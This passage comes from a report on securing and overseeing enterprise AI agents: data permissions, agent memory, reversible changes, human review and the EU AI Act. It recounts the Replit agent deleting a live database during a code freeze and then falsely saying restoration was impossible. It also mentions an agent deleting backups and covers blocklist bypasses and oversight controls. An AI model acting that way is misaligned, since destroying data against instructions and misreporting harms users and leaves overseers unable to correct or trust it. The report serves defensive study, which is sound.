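One way fragmented systems limit agents is by giving them stale copies of data. In the production systems that Budigi and Sirigiri analysed, about 1,800 lines of code kept the separate databases synchronised, and this code was the main source of incidents. They mention one system that gave stale and wrong answers and, in one case, included another customer's documents. But they don't give the number of systems or incidents, so the evidence is thin. Speed seems to matter much less, because a model may take several seconds to answer, while a search limited by date took about 10 milliseconds in the split design and under 1 millisecond in the unified one.

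Poor data can also undermine the permission check. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites one design that became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. For the accounts-payable agent, a duplicate supplier record with an old bank account could be just as harmful. These findings suggest that poor data makes agents less accurate and less secure, but they don't show how often it keeps companies from deploying them.

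### Inherited oversharing

Accurate, current permissions offer little protection if they are too broad. Suppose that years ago someone saved a spreadsheet of negotiated prices in a folder that every employee can open. Nobody noticed, because finding it required knowing the folder's name. An engineer then asks the assistant what the company pays for pumps, and the assistant answers from that spreadsheet. The permission check passes because the engineer has always had access.

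This is inherited oversharing. The excess access existed before the assistant, which removed an unofficial control by making the file easy to find. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, warns that similarity search may bring up sensitive information that people wouldn't have seen through ordinary applications.

In the Oso and Cyera study described earlier, workers did not open 91% of the sensitive data they could reach, and an assistant could make that data much easier to find. But some of those workers had good reasons for their access, and the study didn't measure how often an assistant revealed anything.

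A company can look for widely shared files before it connects an assistant, but a large company may find more than it can review. It can start by connecting only sources that somebody has checked. It can also ask the assistant questions that an ordinary employee shouldn't be able to answer, such as what the directors earn, and trace any answers back to their source files.

*AGL-1* proposes checking the purpose of each search as well as the user's identity. This helps most with specialised agents. An agent that matches invoices has no reason to search personnel files, even if a permission set by mistake lets everyone read them. A general assistant has no narrow purpose to check against, so the company has to correct the permissions.

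### When permitted facts add up to a secret

Suppose a finance clerk may read all of the following:

- travel bookings that show two directors visiting the pump maker's head office three times in a month
- a notice that suspends new long-term contracts for pumps
- an invoice from a law firm that specialises in acquisitions
- a calendar entry for a board meeting about "Project Heron"

The clerk asks the assistant why pump contracts are on hold. The assistant searches all four sources and answers that the company is probably about to buy the pump maker. Only the board and a few advisers are supposed to know this, but the clerk could open every document the assistant used.

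A permission check on each document can't prevent this. Information-flow labels such as those in FIDES don't help either, because the clerk may read all four sources. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, concludes that checking a user's identity before retrieval is no longer enough, since models can infer sensitive information from fragments that look harmless. It describes newer defences that filter individual names and details and check permissions again before text reaches the model. These defences would help here only if one of the details was already restricted.

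A clever clerk could have reached the same conclusion by comparing travel bookings with legal invoices, but few clerks would have done so. An assistant can make such connections for anyone who asks a related question.

The company could screen answers for confidential conclusions, but the screening system would need a list of the company's secrets, and a refusal to discuss the pump maker might confirm the rumour. Restricting combinations of sources is more practical. For example, the company could keep directors' travel out of the assistant's index, or prevent one task from searching both travel and legal records. These restrictions cover only combinations that somebody thought of in advance, and they block some innocent questions about travel budgets.

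Booth and colleagues left several questions open, including whether a user may see such a combined answer, and no general method yet exists for deciding this. The company can reduce the risk considerably by limiting each agent's sources, but this makes the assistant less useful, since much of its value comes from combining scattered information.

### When a memory outlives access to its source

Before losing access to the pump maker's contract, the buyer asked the assistant to summarise it. The assistant saved a note that the pump maker gives an 8% discount on orders above 100 pumps. A week later, the buyer asks for help with a new order. The index now has the correct permissions, so the search results exclude the contract, but they still include the note.

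*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a collaborator leaves a project but the agent still has a note about the project's configuration. The survey argues that the next handover should exclude the configuration. It suggests testing this by running three versions of the same history, in which the collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses and regains it.

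Several experiments suggest that current memory systems handle changes to their sources badly. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems after someone had deleted or corrected a source, or changed the tool it came from. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected summaries, cached results and other items remained available. More than 92% of the agents' later actions in these tests still relied on invalid information.

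In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company policy and the policy that replaced it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1 million. None of the systems enforced the change in every case. Two systems returned both policies, ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and led agents to take the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. The tests covered outdated policies, not users who had lost access, but they show that an agent may still use a record after it has been marked invalid.

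Memory shared by several people is harder still. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether agents respect each person's access rights and delete information on request. It found that current designs remain brittle, though they do well on ordinary recall tests.

### Should derived data inherit restrictions?

In *ClawMMU* (2026), a proposed memory system, an agent may use a derived item only where it may use every source of that item. If the owner revokes a source, every item derived from it becomes invalid.

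Under this rule, the buyer couldn't get the discount from the note. But the rule can be much too strict. Suppose the agent calculates the company's total spending for the year from 20,000 invoices, three of them confidential. The total would become as restricted as those three, although it reveals almost nothing about them. A summary of many documents could end up with no permitted readers.

If the company instead treats each summary as a new document with its own permissions, useful reports can circulate, but anyone could get around a restriction by asking for a summary. As a compromise, summaries can inherit their sources' restrictions by default, with the source's owner approving exceptions such as totals that cover at least 50 invoices. The owner then has to judge how much a total reveals. If a total changes by €48,000 after one new invoice, someone who sees both totals could work out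 the exact amount of that invoice.

The right response also depends on why access ended. If the contract was a forged document, every note based on it should be removed. If the buyer moved to another team, the remaining buyers should keep the note. If the company must by law erase someone's personal data, it may have to remove that person's details from the note but could perhaps keep the rest.

The buyer will also remember the discount, and companies generally rely on confidentiality agreements to deal with that, so a surviving note isn't necessarily a disaster. But it seems reasonable to treat the agent's memory more strictly, because a company can delete an agent's note, and the agent may repeat it to people who never saw the contract.

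There is no agreed rule for derived data, and permissions stored in memory have a similar problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found little research that deals directly with these permissions. The work it covers includes ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to withdraw them dynamically or let them expire.

### Provenance records and retention limits

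Any of these rules requires provenance, a record of where information came from and how it changed. *AGL-1* proposes recording, for each search, the query, the identity of the user or agent, the identifiers and versions of the sources, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. The buyer's note should also link to the version of the contract it came from, so the company can find the note when the contract's permissions change.

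When provenance is complete, Zhao and colleagues' system, MemoRepair, withdraws every affected item before it tries to rebuild any. This guarantees that no invalid items stay in use, and none did in the tests. After deletions, the system restored only 22.4% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Many of the failures were items that couldn't exist without the deleted source.

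Complete provenance is hard to get from a language model. If twelve documents were in the context when the agent wrote its note, the harness can't easily tell which ones influenced it. Recording all twelve is safe, but the note would then inherit restrictions from documents that didn't influence it. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary may also mix facts with an approval, so that a later reader can't tell which source approved what. They suggest linking each claim to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence.

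Retention limits give some protection even when provenance is incomplete. If the agent's notes expire after 30 days, the buyer can't use the discount note for longer than that, but the agent has to relearn useful information. Auditors may need records for years, so the company should keep them in a separate log that the agent can't search. Deleted notes can return when someone restores a backup. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* recommends applying current deletions and access rules to restored memory before the agent uses it.

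### Making changes reversible

An agent's wrong change can be harder to correct than a wrong answer, because it can damage the records the company would need to correct it. Several controls limit what an agent can change or make its changes easier to undo.

| Control | How it could work for the accounts-payable agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only replica | The agent searches an up-to-date copy of the supplier database that it can't modify | It doesn't protect confidential data |
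| Staging area | The agent proposes address changes in a separate table, and another program checks them before applying them | Someone has to decide what counts as a good change |
| Transaction | Thirty address changes take effect together or not at all | Once the changes are final, the transaction can't undo them |
| Limit on bulk operations | The database rejects any attempt to change more than 30 records at once | An agent can make many small changes |
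| Backup | The company restores the records as they were yesterday | It loses today's legitimate changes, unless it can restore only the affected records |
| Separate credentials for test and live systems | The agent's test credentials don't work on live records | Somebody may copy a live credential into the test system |

These controls work better together. For example, an agent could put thirty address changes in a staging area, and a program could then apply them in one transaction. The program would cancel the transaction if it were going to change 400 records instead of thirty.

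The database should enforce the limits, because lists of forbidden commands are easy to get around. A list might block the usual command for deleting files but miss another program that does the same thing. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from public code, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

Staging also spares people from approving every step. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system whose designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse involving 13 agent frameworks. Users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS instead stages the agent's changes and uses snapshots, saved copies of an earlier state, to correct mistakes. Another system, DeltaBox, can save or restore an agent's working state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

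Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or payment. The company can ask a supplier to return money, but Zhou and Zhang point out that no compensating action can undo a disclosure. The agent should therefore finish its reversible work, such as matching and drafting, before it sends anything outside the company.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

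Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could still delete the data because development and the live application used the same database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later said it had panicked when its queries returned no results. That explanation, like any agent's account of its own actions, may not be accurate.

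The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack found that Replit's guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Some controls would have worked much better than others:

- **Separate databases and credentials** would have prevented the loss. The agent could have deleted only test data.
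- **A read-only replica** would also have protected the live data, but the agent would still have needed a test database to build the application.
- **A limit on bulk deletions** would probably have stopped the command, provided that it also covered deleting a whole table at once.
- **A transaction** would have helped only if something outside the agent had checked the result before making it final.
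- **A backup** couldn't have prevented the deletion but could reverse it, as the recovery showed.

The code freeze was only an instruction, so it couldn't block the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

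According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it only through a replica. The development workspace and the published application have separate connection details, so the agent normally connects to test data. Under the old system, a copied application could keep using the original's database, and Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026.

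The agent can still affect live data in one way. When a user publishes an application, changes that the agent made to the structure of the test database also apply to the live one. If the agent has removed a column, publishing can delete the live data in that column. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy, and applies them only after the user approves. Renaming a table deletes its live data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

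A backup offers less protection if the agent can delete it too. The agent that Kontsevoy described deleted a company's backups along with its database. Access to backups should therefore require credentials that no agent holds, and someone should test the backups regularly without relying on the agent's reports.

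## What makes human oversight meaningful

Several of the controls described so far leave the hardest cases to a person. Progent can refer every expansion of an agent's permissions to a reviewer, Meta's rule requires supervision when an agent has all three risky properties, and Replit asks the user before it applies a change that could delete live data. These controls depend on meaningful oversight, which means the people involved can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time.

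Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user. For example, a finance clerk who wants today's invoices cleared must also look for reasons to stop them.

### When a person can act

Forms of oversight differ mainly in when the person can act.

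| Form | For the pump invoice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A manager agrees to "match the invoice, then draft a payment" before the agent starts | The agent may find something the plan didn't cover, or depart from the plan |
| Approving each action | A clerk approves or rejects the draft before it takes effect | Requests pile up, and each can look harmless on its own |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | A clerk follows the agent's work and can stop it | The agent may act faster than the clerk can react |
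| Reviewing afterwards | An accountant checks yesterday's payments | Some effects are permanent |

The first two are forms of human-in-the-loop oversight, because the agent waits for a decision. Approving a plan takes the least time, but it's easy to trust a plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

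Many products combine several forms of oversight. OpenAI designed Operator, a 2025 agent that worked in a web browser, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise actively. Operator also declined some high-risk tasks.

Products also differ in what the person can do with a request. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the person to confirm a call, or hand control back so that the person can change its details or add context. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which tool calls a person must approve, edit or reject. If the agent drafts a payment for all 44 pumps on the invoice, a clerk who can edit the draft can reduce it to the 40 pumps on the order, while a clerk who can only approve or reject it must either overpay the supplier or not pay it.

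Claude Code lets a user interrupt the agent in the middle of a task, either to stop it or to redirect it. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a graduated response that starts with slowing the agent's tool calls or isolating sensitive resources and ends with a permanent shutdown. The agent must not be able to interfere with these controls, so Singapore's guidance on the open-source agent OpenClaw recommends running kill switches on a separate control system.

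Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is more useful if the reviewer can reverse them. Google Cloud has suggested "undo stacks", which bundle actions so that a person can reverse them as a unit, although this can't recover a payment.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, and if the person knows that the action is needed, is able to carry it out and wants to. This gives four conditions:

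- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any of the available actions and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

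Sterz and colleagues consider oversight effective if and only if the overseer meets all four conditions, and they use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so in their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the case. A clerk who checks a €200 stationery bill needs to know less than one who checks a new bank account. Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular clerk's check is good enough.

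The conditions for meaningful oversight depend on the overseer's job as well as the software. Sterz and colleagues say that variety, autonomy and feedback help make oversight work motivating, and warn that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, similarly suggests that more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions.

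### Four reviewers of the same payment

The €48,000 draft payment discussed earlier is for the pump maker whose bank details someone fraudulently changed the day before. Four companies each have a reviewer for this payment, so all four could truthfully tell an auditor that a person checks it.

| Reviewer | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Sees only the payment total | Epistemic access |
| Can't refuse a payment without missing a daily target | Fitting intentions |
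| Sees everything but has five seconds | Epistemic access |
| Reviews the payment after the money has left | Causal power |

A reviewer who sees only the total can't tell that the account has changed, however long they study the screen. Showing the old and new account numbers would solve this problem, which more training or motivation would not.

The reviewer with the target has causal power, because a refusal would stop the payment. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options like this, which are real but unattractive, from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. But the target gives the reviewer an interest in approving, much like the role conflict they describe in a recruiter who has to check for unfairness and also fill the shortlist with the strongest candidates. If a supervisor routinely released every payment that the reviewer refused, the reviewer would also lack causal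 power.

A reviewer can't compare an invoice, an order and two account numbers in five seconds, so they don't have meaningful access to that information even if it's all on the screen. If the payment goes out automatically when the five seconds end, the reviewer may also lose the power to stop it.

A reviewer who checks this payment after it is made cannot prevent it, though the bank may be able to recall it. The same reviewer may still oversee next week's payments effectively if they can block the new account or suspend the agent. A company should therefore specify which risk each reviewer is supposed to reduce.

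None of the four shows a failure of self-control, which can happen even when a clerk has the right information, enough time and a real veto. After approving 180 correct drafts since morning, the clerk may fully intend to read draft 181 and still not take it in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

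### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with weapons that select their own targets. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what that required. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for such control.

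Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it, and must be disposed to act differently if those reasons or facts were different. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. An accounts-payable agent that judged invoices by a familiar logo would have the same defect, so it could handle hundreds of genuine invoices correctly and then accept a forgery.

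The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation. That person needn't have been in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a manager who sets the five-second limit knowing how it will affect the reviews can be responsible for a missed fraud.

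Both accounts draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who tie moral responsibility to a kind of control over one's actions. Both also hold that having a human in the loop is not enough. Sterz and colleagues assess a particular overseer, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole system, including its operators, so the two accounts sometimes reach different conclusions.

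A rule that blocks payments to any account changed in the past 30 days can help with tracking even when no overseer is present, because it still responds to the finance manager's reason for caution. If an agent faithfully carries out a dishonest manager's fraud, the manager would fail the test of fitting intentions, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

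The accounts are more useful together. The four conditions help a company find what is wrong with a reviewer's job, while tracking and tracing are better for deciding whether the company needs a reviewer at that point and who else should answer for the result.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires effective human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems fall into two groups. The first is the sensitive uses in Annex III. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also mentions biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

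Invoice matching isn't on these lists, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover the accounts-payable agent. It would probably cover an agent that ranks the same company's job applicants.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

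- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

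Sterz and colleagues find that most of Article 14 matches their conditions. Understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop it correspond to causal power and self-control. Article 14 has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, so it would help the reviewer with the daily target least. A court might still decide that a company which penalises refusals hasn't given its overseers proper authority or support.

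They also criticise the list for mixing a concrete stop button with a vague duty to understand limitations. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion, and the system's output but not its input. Leaving out the input would matter for the €48,000 payment, because the draft can look normal to someone who never sees the invoice or the change of account behind it. Hsu and colleagues add that the Act requires oversight without defining a scale of autonomy.

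Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It and the other high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

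Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so whether an existing agent must comply will largely depend on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant design change.

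The same regulation weakened a duty that also covers ordinary agents. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop it.

### Can an oversight requirement make things worse?

Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, argued in 2022 that oversight requirements can legitimise flawed systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

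1. A policy permits a risky system on condition that a person oversees it.
2. There is little evidence that people can do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs and sometimes override correct ones.
3. The requirement therefore makes the system seem acceptable without correcting its flaws.
4. Institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before they rely on that oversight.

The security team might object to letting the accounts-payable agent draft payments to recently changed accounts, then drop the objection when the project team replies that a clerk approves every payment. If the clerk sees only totals, the company has given the agent a dangerous permission because of a check that can't catch the fraud, and it would have been safer with neither the permission nor the clerk's approval.

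Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They argue against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. This is a good reply to the claim that oversight never works, but it doesn't contradict Green's demand for evidence. A definition can help the company decide what to look for, but the company still has to check whether its own clerk meets the conditions.

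Mitchell and colleagues make a different case for keeping people involved. Nobody can test every sequence of an agent's actions before deployment, so some problems will need attention while the agent runs. The need for capable overseers doesn't make a clerk capable, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves argue that overseeing agents can erode the skills the job requires.

The disagreement matters most when there is no evidence either way. Green puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, which seems right for changes to bank details but excessive for sorting invoices into folders.

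The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger to the overseer, which she calls the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it. After the fraud, the log records that the clerk approved the payment at 09:04, but it may not record that the screen displayed only a total, or who designed the screen.

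One reply is that responsibility requires control. Sterz and colleagues argue that the clerk who sees only totals lacks the knowledge needed for moral responsibility, so blaming the clerk would be a mistake, though they caution that legal responsibility can work differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think it unfair to blame someone without the relevant control, and say such blame may be hard to enforce in court. Tracing would direct attention to whoever designed the screen or chose to rely on it.

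This doesn't excuse every operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who use a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. A finance manager who had two weeks to try the approval screen and never opened it may share the responsibility, even though nothing on the screen could have revealed the fraud that day. The duty is weaker for a junior clerk who had no say over the screen and whose complaints nobody answered.

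Removing all responsibility from reviewers could also make them less careful, because people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may approve outputs they doubt if they must file a report each time they override the system. A company that asks reviewers to explain refusals could also ask them to explain a random sample of approvals, so that approving isn't always the easier choice.

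### Testing whether a human check is real

Hsu and colleagues offer a way for an organisation to measure whether oversight is meaningful. In the middle tier of their five autonomy tiers, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. An agent qualifies for this tier only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them; settings that require approval are not enough. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the agent belongs in the next tier, where it handles whole tasks alone and asks for help when it is uncertain.

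The easiest evidence to collect is what the reviewer's screen displays. If it leaves out the destination account, the company knows without any statistics that the reviewer can't check that account. The company should also test the veto by rejecting a harmless draft and confirming that no payment goes out, because a queue with its own credential might send the payment anyway.

A short **approval time** can rule out a careful review. A clerk who spends five seconds on each draft would get through 200 in under 17 minutes. But a long approval time is weak evidence of a careful review, because the clerk may have opened the draft and left it. Patterns in approval times are more informative, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex.

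**Edit and rejection rates** show whether reviewers ever intervene, but they depend on the quality of the agent as well as the reviewer. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The rejection rate is then

r = e·c + (1 − e)·f.

A reviewer's rejection rate doesn't show whether they are catching errors. Suppose 2% of an agent's drafts are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those drafts, but a reviewer who rejects 2% of drafts at random has the same rejection rate. At 200 drafts a day, each rejects about four, but the random reviewer catches a wrong one only about once every two and a half working weeks. A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Edit counts have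 the same problem, because a clerk can correct spelling all day without checking an account number.

**Planted errors** measure c more directly. The company inserts drafts with known mistakes, blocks them from taking effect and counts how many the reviewers catch. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence, even if the planted errors are typical of real ones. They may well not be, because a wrong total is easy to plant and spot, whereas a real fraud may involve an account change in another system. Reviewers may also become more alert once they know about the test.

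Estimating how many wrong drafts get through requires both the share of drafts a reviewer correctly rejects and the share of planted errors they catch. If a clerk correctly rejects 1% of all drafts and catches half of the planted errors, about 2% of drafts are probably wrong and half of those get through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones.

**Time to competent control** matters when an agent works alone and hands over to a person. Hsu and colleagues separate it from the time to acknowledge an alert, because someone can click "OK" long before understanding the situation. They also count the actions the agent takes during the delay. If the agent drafts two payments a second and the manager needs four minutes to understand the problem and take over, it will draft another 480 payments unless it pauses. People may respond more slowly on a Friday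 evening, when nobody expects an alert, than in a drill. The measure also doesn't cover problems the agent fails to report, so they separately assess whether the agent asks for help at the right times.

Fitting intentions are the hardest to test, and none of these measures captures them well. A reviewer might catch every planted error in a quiet week but approve doubtful payments when a target is close. The company could compare rejection rates on days when reviewers are ahead of their targets and days when they are behind. If the rate is much lower when they are behind, and the invoices are otherwise similar, the target is probably affecting the reviews.

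Any of these measures can lose its value once reviewers know their managers judge them by it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A clerk who needs to average 60 seconds per draft can leave the window open without reading. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to assess performance. Reporting results for the whole team would reduce both problems. It would also suit the purpose of the tests, since a reviewer who misses the changed account may have a badly designed screen or too many drafts to read.

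## How well people catch an agent's errors

Anthropic ran a large test with planted errors before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode automatically screens an agent's actions. Most of the other evidence also comes from software development. Very little comes from finance departments, so the figures apply only loosely to a clerk who approves payments.

### One dangerous command per tester

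Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. As Anthropic describes it, the experiment went like this:

1. Each tester worked in a test environment, away from their own codebase, and approved or rejected the agent's requests to run commands.
2. Partway through the session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen was false, so approving it did no harm.
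3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the request.
4. Auto mode's classifier, a model that decides which actions to block, judged the same commands.

The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered.

Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore agreed on 247 commands, blocking 137 and allowing 110.

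| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. A second check is most useful where the first one fails, but the testers did worse there, blocking 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Commands that look harmless to a classifier may well look harmless to a person too.

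Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated approval requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

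Fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have blocked about 179 commands, less than a fifth of what the classifier blocked. Most testers missed the command even early in a session, so cutting the number of prompts would not by itself make them good reviewers.

The stakes were artificial, and it's hard to know which way this affected the result. A tester might have recognised the danger but approved the command anyway, reasonably assuming that nothing in a test environment matters, and this would have counted as a miss. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them have a reason to be more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment. A fair comparison needs that figure too, because a classifier that blocked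 everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the article that announced the new default. Willison accepts that people stop paying attention to constant requests, but points out that auto mode would have let 11% of these commands through. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the testers would probably still have done worse than auto mode in a more realistic study of similar prompts, though the exact rates could be quite different.

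*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. Some participants wrote policies in advance instead of approving each action, and those policies blocked even less.

### Approval rates in everyday use

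Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many approve reflexively, which is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous command can still approve 99.9% of prompts. Users must then be rejecting nearly all of the other 3% for reasons other than danger, such as a clumsy way of doing the task.

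The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do engage with plans. But a plan involves more questions of preference than a single command does, and a user may reject one because it uses the wrong software library or does too much at once. Nobody has measured how many dangerous plans people catch.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In Anthropic's data from mid-2026:

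- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) in advance.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gives them, which is nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules.
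- 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

None of this shows up in the 97%, because a command that somebody approved in advance no longer produces a prompt.

Some prompts also give even a careful reader very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which comes from the designers of the YoloFS file system described earlier, reports that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 mishaps studied. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some mishaps involved both. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code, and the person approving it sees only the name. The collection covers only mishaps, so it leaves out cases in which a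 reviewer prevented one.

In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

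These interruptions may not catch dangerous actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% chose risky or destructive commands. An experienced user could therefore be good at keeping an agent on task and still approve a command that deletes the wrong files.

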